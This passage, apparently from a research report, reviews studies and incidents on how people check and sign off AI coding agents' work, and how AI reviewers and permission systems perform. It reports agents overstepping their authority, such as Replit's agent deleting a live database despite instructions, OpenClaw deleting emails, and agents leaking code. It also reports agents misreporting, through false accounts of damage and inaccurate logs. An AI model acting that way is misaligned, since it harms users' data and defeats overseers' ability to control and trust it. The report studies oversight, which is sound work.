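A permission prompt shows the owner one command, but a finished change results from dozens of choices, and the owner saw hardly any of them. The refund change might alter 30 lines in one file. Those lines contain the rounding rule the agent chose, but not the two rules it could have chosen instead. The second copy of the formula, in the email code, doesn't appear because the agent never touched it. To judge the change, the owner has to work out what the agent decided, what it left alone, and whether it was right each time.

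### Silent defects in code that passes its checks

For *Looks Fine to Me*, published in October 2026, researchers in Singapore and at the MIT Media Lab asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect but passed the checks in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing the code over, they could read it, edit it, run it with their own inputs or question the agent.

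One task called for a function that totals a member's charges. The silent defect was that the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they handed over code with a defect still in it, they were usually sure of their work. In 34 of these 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

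| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people looked for problems, but in 29 of the 43 failures they never tested anything related to the task's particular risks. Some simply asked the agent to check its own code, without naming a requirement or an unusual case.

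Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't. Some of the extra five minutes presumably went into repairing the defect rather than finding it.

Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed, so regular use of an agent may not teach people to check its work.

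People's confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was right, but they had a better sense of how carefully they had checked it. They rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Asking the owner "What did you check?" at sign-off may therefore be more useful than asking "Are you sure?", though the researchers didn't test this.

After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had really performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and they recognised it more often when they saw it. Practice may explain part of the gain.

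A failure visible during the work had a weaker effect. The short-lived alertness mentioned earlier (a catch rate of 50% in the next task, but 9% one task later) is based on only 24 and 11 attempts, and the 11 came from six people. The researchers call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, people caught about the same share of silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

The overall catch rate of 39% is close to the 40% in the shop's earlier examples, but the rate varied widely between defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the ignored refunds, while only one of 12 fixed a timetable function that merged two classes when one ended exactly when the next began. With the shop's costs, if an agent is 95% sure, guessing has an expected cost of about €8 when the owner would catch a mistake as easily as the ignored refunds, and about €23 when it is as hard to spot as the merged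 classes. A question costs €10, so the agent should ask only in the second case.

The tasks were short and nothing depended on them, and one participant admitted to making less effort for that reason. An owner with real money at stake might read more carefully. But participants had every requirement in writing, whereas the shop's owner never wrote down a rounding rule and so has nothing to compare the code with.

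### Long logs and shorter displays

A record of the agent's steps could help people reconstruct its choices if they can find the steps that matter. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a team led by Microsoft Research studied this with Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that browses the web. The three studies used early versions of the interface and its successors, and each involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

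In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could consult a full log with screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed that.

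Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and the logs could also be wrong. One person read that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart contained two. A log written by the agent is partly the agent's own account of what happened, so an owner who reads every line may still be misled.

The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the main steps. A cited summary explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the assumptions the agent had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick for each requirement met.

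| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences, but the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did worst. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. For the refunds, "read the code, changed the formula, ran the tests" is a reasonable process whichever rounding rule the agent picked.

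For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain log, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers report percentages and averages, which imply these counts:

| | Plain log | New interface |
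|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 4.5 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
| Average confidence in wrong answers accepted (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, but only because people stopped rejecting right answers. They missed 46% of errors with either interface. They found errors faster with the new interface, but were also more confident when they missed an error. The study had 12 participants, so the estimates of these differences are imprecise.

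The ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own record, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

People may reject an output at sign-off because seeing it changed what they want, even if the agent made no mistake. In the first study, several people changed their goal after seeing a partial or finished result, for example by adding dishes to an order once they had seen the menu. The shop's owner might likewise have no opinion about rounding until they see €9.99 on the screen. An earlier question would help only if it showed the owner that amount.

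### How developers check agents' work in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Twelve worked at the same large company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before today's longer-running agents.

The developers supervised their agents by setting limits and standing instructions in advance, planning the work with them, watching them run, and reviewing the results. They rarely watched closely. Many split their work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly, which left little to monitor and made each result easier to test.

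Developers still found the result difficult to review because they hadn't written the code. One compared it to reading someone else's handwriting. Another struggled to change a font size in code an agent had produced. After each correction, the developer also had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code while fixing the problem. In the ask-or-proceed formula, this raises r, the effort of redoing work after sign-off catches an error.

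To save time, developers used four shortcuts:

- They approved the plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summary, its explanations or the names of the functions.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know well. One felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers.

A reviewer who relied on any one of these shortcuts would probably miss a wrong rounding rule. The tests and a second agent may rely on the same assumption as the first agent. A plan to "fix the rounding" is consistent with all three rules, and a summary stating that refunds now have two decimal places would be true even if the rule were wrong.

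Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is especially risky, because skilled programmers caught more silent defects. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the code looked legitimate, and released it. Someone new to a language may not recognise faults in the code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since reading everything would use up much of the time the agent saves. Developers also put more effort into reviewing when the stakes were higher, which is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly. One read and approved every line in serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

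Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined public records of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. AI tools alone had reviewed most of the others, and only about 16% of all the pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody looked, because a developer can test a change privately and then accept it without comment. People's work also goes without recorded review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no recorded review.

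### AI code review before sign-off

An AI reviewer can read the finished change before the owner does and point out possible defects. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer OpenAI built into Codex for this purpose. It is separate from Codex's Auto-review, which judges single actions.

OpenAI's AI code reviewer can search the whole project and run the code, whereas many earlier AI reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped a GPT-5 model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms, and special training improved the model further.

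A designer must then decide how certain the reviewer should be before it comments. Precision is the share of its comments that identify a real problem, and recall is the share of real problems it comments on. OpenAI deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

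The cost saved depends on what the owner would have caught anyway. With the shop's figures, an error costs €500 if the owner misses it and €40 if the owner catches it at sign-off. A correct comment that leads the owner to the error therefore saves €460 multiplied by the chance that the owner would otherwise have missed it. Suppose checking a comment costs €5 and a false alarm costs another €10:

| Errors the owner catches without help | Average saving from a correct comment | Comment if the chance of being correct is above |
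|---|---|---|
| 80% | €92 | 15% |
| 40% | €276 | 5% |

An owner who catches fewer errors should receive more warnings, including ones that are less likely to be correct. But too many false warnings may lead the owner to ignore the correct ones as well.

OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written on its own. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. These figures suggest that many comments are useful, although authors can act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. The figures don't give a miss rate, because the other 64% of Codex's pull requests may have been sound or may have contained defects the reviewer didn't see.

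Other AI reviewers appear to be noisier. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5% of people's. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), projects accepted 45% of pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. The pull requests may have differed in quality from the start, so the gap doesn't show that human review improved them.

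Measuring the miss rate requires changes with known defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 real pull requests, each of which had introduced a bug that someone later fixed. The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by the quality of its comments would have overestimated how many bugs it caught.

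The best systems in that test used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and they didn't run the code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested newer models that could. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and further checks. The reviewers accepted many of the wrong ones:

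| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

False alarms were much rarer. Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers rejected correct changes in 27 of 315 reviews, or 9%. A review by Opus cost about nine cents on average, far less than the cost of the owner's time.

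The miss rates may overstate how often reviewers were wrong. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. But these changes had all passed their tests already, which is the situation an owner faces at sign-off. Shen and colleagues conclude that no setting is strong enough to decide alone, and Pereira and colleagues recommend using AI reviewers to help people, not replace them.

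Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. The harm this does depends on the type of error. Suppose the owner catches 40% of all errors, and the AI reviewer catches 55% of ordinary bugs but no wrong rounding rules, because it reads the same vague request as the agent. Of 100 errors of each type, this many would get through:

| Type of error | No AI review | AI review and an equally careful owner | AI review and an owner who approves whatever passes it |
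|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 27 | 45 |
| Wrong rounding rule | 60 | 60 | 100 |

Even an owner who stopped reading would let through fewer ordinary bugs than before, but would catch no wrong rounding rules. An owner with limited time should therefore concentrate on the choices that the AI reviewer can't judge. The table assumes that the two checks miss ordinary bugs independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, more than 27 would get through.

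### What to give the person who signs off

These results suggest giving the approver a short review package with four parts: the requirements, the agent's assumptions, evidence for each, and a list of what nobody checked. For the refund change, it might contain the following:

| Part | Example | Test on people judging finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Every refund has at most two decimal places | Tested together with assumptions and links: faster, with no fewer misses |
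| Assumptions | Each refund is rounded down, so three separate returns give €9.99 | Tested only in that combination |
| Evidence | A link to the test of the mug order and its result | Links tested only in that combination; results for other forms of evidence are mixed |
| What nobody checked | No test covers the email receipts | Not tested separately, although the same interface marked some requirements as "unknown" |

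None of these studies showed that the full package raises the share of errors people catch. The most encouraging evidence comes from permission prompts, where people approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the user's restriction and the combined effect of earlier steps. The benefit may not carry over to finished changes, which are harder to judge than a single request.

Evidence helps only if the approver can judge it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a result. An assertion for the shop might be that a refund never exceeds the price paid. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. They were about equally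 confident in both cases.

Explaining the assertions in plain language brought no overall improvement. When an explanation didn't match the assertion, people were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with a good one. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), asking an AI assistant for help increased the workload of people reading code. The researchers think this is because readers had to check the assistant's account as well as the code.

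Concrete examples may be easier to use. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports that people found evaluating AI-written code less mentally demanding when the assistant also gave them test cases. An owner who can't read an assertion can still see that returning three mugs gives a refund of €9.99. But the example must be one where the possible rules give different results.

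The agent shouldn't be the only source of the package, because it can't list an assumption it never noticed. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe ARCTIC, a system at Meta that compares what a developer wanted with what the agent did:

1. One model works out the purpose of the change from the conversation, plans and related documents, without seeing the code.
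2. Another describes in words what the code change does, without seeing the agent's summary.
3. A third compares the two and scores how far the change departs from the purpose, including risky additions nobody requested.

ARCTIC also picks out the few parts of the code that most need a person's attention. On 118 changes, its scores agreed closely with those of human raters. During the rollout at Meta, showing the scores reduced misalignment between code and purpose by a further 5.76 percentage points. Meta traced no defects to changes that their authors had reviewed with the system, but it could count only defects that someone had noticed. None of these figures measures how often reviewers miss problems.

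For the refunds, the comparison would probably find no departure, because rounding down satisfies "fix the rounding". The description from the second step could still help, because the owner can disagree with "Rounds each refund down to the cent" without reading the code.

The list of what nobody checked has the least evidence behind it, but it addresses the most common failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, where people made general checks and never tested the requirement that mattered. The paper proposes highlighting untested requirements and helping people build a suitable test. If the list includes "No test covers the email receipts", the shop's owner could, for example, send a refund email to their own address and read the amount.

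## What happened in real use when checks were reduced

The evidence from real use comes from company records, public complaints and a few well-documented accidents. It shows what happened after people reduced the checks, but rarely how many errors went unnoticed. In most of the experiments so far, researchers could count the errors people missed because they knew where the errors were, but nobody has a complete list of errors in ordinary work.

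### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of continuous work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

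Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns could be stopping most of the agent's mistakes or very few of them, so the interruption rate doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes.

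The study also had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 pauses by the agent and 500,000 interruptions by people. These were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
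| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Almost half of Claude's stops (48%) were about a choice or an unclear request, like the shop's rounding rule. A reviewer model that approves actions can't settle those. Users most often interrupted Claude because it lacked information or had something wrong, and in some of those cases it could presumably have asked first. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic warns that it may still be stopping at the wrong moments.

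Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent would succeed more often and need less correction, so these figures can't show that stepping in less was harmless or helpful. They also cover different work, since the interventions are averaged over all sessions and the success rate is for the hardest tasks only.

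Claude also judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded, so it could easily have counted a task with an unnoticed defect as a success. To measure the effect of fewer interventions, Anthropic would have to randomly assign similar tasks to closer or looser supervision and check the results independently.

### Harm with and without permission prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of auto mode as the default gives a more direct comparison. The company took Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had a model grade each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Severity ran from 0 (such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company), with deleting rows from a live database scoring 7.

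In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent did harm of at least severity level 7 that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity cutoff Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, though, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions its systems flagged in each mode. The gap could disappear if they flagged auto-mode sessions more readily, as in this invented example:

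| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 63 (2.4%) |

Here each mode has 63 bad sessions per 100,000. If the systems flagged auto-mode sessions less readily, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than the published figures show.

Users had also chosen their own mode, so the manual sessions may look worse because of the work people did in them. Someone working on a live database, for example, has a good reason to keep manual approval and could also do level-7 damage. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

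The grading model may also have introduced error, because it had to decide whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Auto mode's classifier often gets this wrong by treating a vague remark as consent. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will record some of the classifier's misses as harm the user requested, and the 2.4% will not include them.

The experiment with 1,053 testers avoided the selection problem by giving people and the classifier the same commands, and its results also favoured auto mode. Together, the two results make it unlikely that replacing prompts with the classifier made typical users less safe. They don't support removing both checks, since every session in the comparison had either prompts or the classifier.

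### When nobody can undo the action

An error that a weak check misses does little harm if someone can reverse it. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its service for developers are irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). At that rate, an agent that takes hundreds of actions may well take several irreversible ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 public reports of damaged, deleted or leaked files, covering February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 involve confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% of users lost something permanently, 29% needed substantial effort to recover, and 31% recovered easily. People tend to publicise their worst losses, so the 40% is probably too high for file accidents in general.

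Users could not rely on the agent to warn them when something went wrong. In 68% of the reports that described its reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account of events. Most users noticed the damage at once, but 10% discovered it only later.

Users had turned off prompts in 28% of the reports (80), but that doesn't show how much riskier automatic approval is, because nobody knows what share of all sessions ran that way. The researchers found that the model contributed to 168 reports, the harness to 218 and user review to 105. Reports usually had more than one cause (about 1.7 on average), and a missing approval was often just the last of several safeguards to fail.

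An accident in July 2025 shows that whether an action is reversible can depend on the system's design. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies from a live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a freeze on all changes, and that Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it manually.

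Replit's agent ignored a check that existed only as an instruction, and nothing else kept it away from the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones and improve its tools for restoring earlier versions. The company also began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases is the most relevant change here, because it protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions again.

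YoloFS, a system built by the researchers behind the 290 reports, works on a similar principle. It sets aside every change an agent makes to files until the user accepts it, and lets the agent inspect and undo the effects of each command. In tests on 11 tasks where a command did hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the harmful changes to be part of the job, so only the user's final review could stop them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual and interrupted users less.

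With this, the shop could safely let the agent edit files without prompts, provided the owner reads the changes before accepting them. It would not help once the agent has sent an email or read a password, so YoloFS still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

### When the agent loses or ignores an instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, it deleted hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

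Yue had used the same set-up on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw shortened the conversation, a step called compaction, and her instruction was lost. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The weeks of success were weak evidence that the set-up would work on her real inbox, because the test inbox was probably never large enough to trigger compaction.

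Accounts of the damage differ. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) states only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails, and the public accounts all rest on what Yue posted. In every version, the approval step existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and compaction removed it. An enforced prompt before each deletion would have survived compaction. OpenClaw later told Yue that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval in future, but that rule protects her only if the agent keeps reading and following it.

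In the file-damage study, the agent ignored an instruction in 38 reports. In 28 reports, including some of the same ones, compaction or a similar process had removed an instruction from the agent's context. The difference matters to designers because a better model may follow more of the instructions in its context but can't follow one that has been removed.

### When the limits of authority are vague

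Yue stated her limit clearly, but many users don't, so the agent has to infer what it may do from a request about something else. In one case inside Anthropic, the company reports, someone requested read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role that would have given full administrative control of the account. Auto mode stopped the action.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents overstep in this way when no outside control stops them. They collected 44 real cases and developed them into 286 test tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts some of the user's sensitive code in a forum reply without authorisation.

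Four models attempted every task in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something outside its authority. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, harness and effort. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

These rates don't measure the risk in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues started from known failures, added pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, and left the forbidden action technically possible. But they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others. The tasks were also short, with a five-minute limit.

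The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs in which it completed the task. An owner who checks only the finished work could therefore approve a correct refund formula without learning that the agent had posted the shop's code online to get help with it.

Agents asked the user something before finishing in 32% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. If the questions caused the whole difference, asking in the remaining 68% of runs as well would prevent about five cases of overstepping per 100 runs, or one for every 13 runs with an added question. At the shop's €10 a question, each case avoided would cost about €130. That is cheap if the agent might otherwise overwrite the customer database, but expensive if it would only have archived some old emails.

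The real benefit of asking could be smaller, because in more cautious runs the agent may have both asked more questions and overstepped less. The association remained, however, after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and task type. The simulated user also replied at once and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, whereas real users approve nearly all permission prompts.

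Agents may also fail to ask even when they can recognise that they should. *DelegationBench* compared what models judged right in a scenario with what they did when acting in it. The models asked less often than their own judgments suggested they should.

User complaints show a similar pattern. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies reports of agents mishandling delegated work. The agent went beyond the task in 498 of them, took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without seeking confirmation in 276, and asked unnecessarily in only 81. People are probably more likely to post about a deleted folder than about a tiresome question, so the counts don't prove that agents ask too little. But they suggest that designers will mostly hear complaints about questions the agent didn't ask.

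### When the final review is weak

Fewer interruptions during the work can mean more finished work to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though the people who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. An owner who had to review 25% more changes in the same amount of time would have 20% less time for each.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, examined what happened to reviews as AI reviewers arrived. They analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects on GitHub, and compared each project before it used AI reviewers with the same project after it had adopted AI agents that could look up project files and run tools. Review time is in days per 1,000 changed lines:

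| How the projects adopted AI review | Share of projects | Review time before AI | Change after agents arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 days | 2.5 days less |
| Rapidly, with earlier language-model reviewers | 22% | 5.4 days | No significant change |
| Rapidly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 days | 4.5 days less |

The gains in speed may come partly from how speed was measured. The measure was days per 1,000 lines, so a 1,000-line change that takes two days counts as twice as fast as a 500-line change that takes the same time. In the two groups that got faster, reviews involving agents were more likely to cover very large changes.

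The increase in speed came with more warning signs in the review process, such as very large changes or missing descriptions. Zhong and colleagues found at least one in 69–76% of reviews by people alone and in 78–94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the increase came from a single sign, one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A tool that reviews every change will trigger that sign automatically. The sign may still indicate a real risk, because a reviewer that checks everything can miss the same kind of error every time. The study didn't count defects, so it can't show whether more of them got through.

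Its closer look at individual reviews gives more reason for concern. When an agent started the review, or several agents took part, an agent took over the inspection in 75–95% of cases, posting a summary of the change before a person added one short comment. In one example, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project accepted the change. Some of these people may have read the code carefully without saying so. But judging by the comment, this person approved the change because it looked reasonable, without having been able to reproduce the bug it was supposed to fix.

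Companies may respond to failures by requiring stricter sign-off, but it is disputed whether Amazon did so in March 2026. Early that month, some shoppers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, cites a Financial Times report about an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. The email reportedly announced that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement.

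The two sides also disagree about the cause. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times reported that a document for an internal meeting had linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes, among other factors, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting. Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames systems that let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. It had similarly attributed a smaller interruption in December 2025 to misconfigured access controls, not AI.

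Amazon has an interest in playing down the role of AI, and its explanation is hard to check from outside. If that explanation is correct, a sign-off limited to AI-written code would not have covered the wiki incident, because there was no such code to review. The engineer was checking the agent's advice, and could have caught the error only by finding out that the wiki page was out of date.

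## What makes a human sign-off meaningful

A second signature, like the one Amazon reportedly asked its senior engineers for, helps only if the signer can recognise a bad change and stop it. Lawyers and researchers usually agree that the approver needs information about the output, the competence to judge it, enough time and the authority to refuse it, and should sometimes use that authority.

### Measuring each condition

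| Condition | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Ask the approver, before they decide, what the change does and assumes | Displaying a document doesn't show that anyone understood it |
| Competence | Plant known errors, and sometimes have the approver do the task without the agent | Someone who spots slips may still miss wrong assumptions |
| Time | Compare the minutes spent with the size and difficulty of the change | The approver may have left the window open over lunch |
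| Authority | Check whether refusals stopped the work, and what happened to those who refused | People who expect trouble may never refuse |
| Actual refusals | Compare refusals with the number of outputs later found to be bad | A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the refusals were right |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest some warning signs that are easier to collect because software can record them automatically. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or fail to rise as the agent's work gets more complex. Reviewers may also stop asking for more information when the stakes go up. None of these signs is conclusive, since a reviewer may know the code better by now. Staff who know their employer tracks review time can also make it look longer.

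The refusal rate is particularly easy to misread. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are bad. One approver refuses 20 of the bad ones and 19 good ones. Another refuses 39 changes at random, of which about two are bad. Both have a refusal rate of 3.9%, but the first catches about ten times as many bad changes.

Having no refusals at all is more informative. If 5% of changes are bad and the owner catches 40% of those, the chance of no refusals in 200 changes is below 2%. An owner who has approved 200 in a row is therefore probably either catching less than 40% of the bad changes or using an agent that makes bad changes less than 5% of the time.

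Authority also depends on what the approver stands to gain. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an approval should give it, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The shop's owner can't follow the first recommendation, because the owner is the only person available and wants the refunds fixed. But the owner also bears the loss from any mistake, unlike an employee with a weekly quota of finished changes.

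### What European law asks of the person

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets human oversight rules only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must also suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of July 2026.

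Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output. This is a modest demand, because awareness may not change what people do. In the vigilance experiments, urging people to pay attention had no effect. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum review time or the share of errors reviewers must catch.

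The EU AI Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border uses. If each person independently caught 40% of wrong matches, together they would catch 64%. They would catch fewer if the same problem, such as a blurred photograph, misled them both.

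Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to appoint overseers with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

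A company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "approve" on every automated decision, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the automated result has no real influence on it, so the decision still counts as fully automated.

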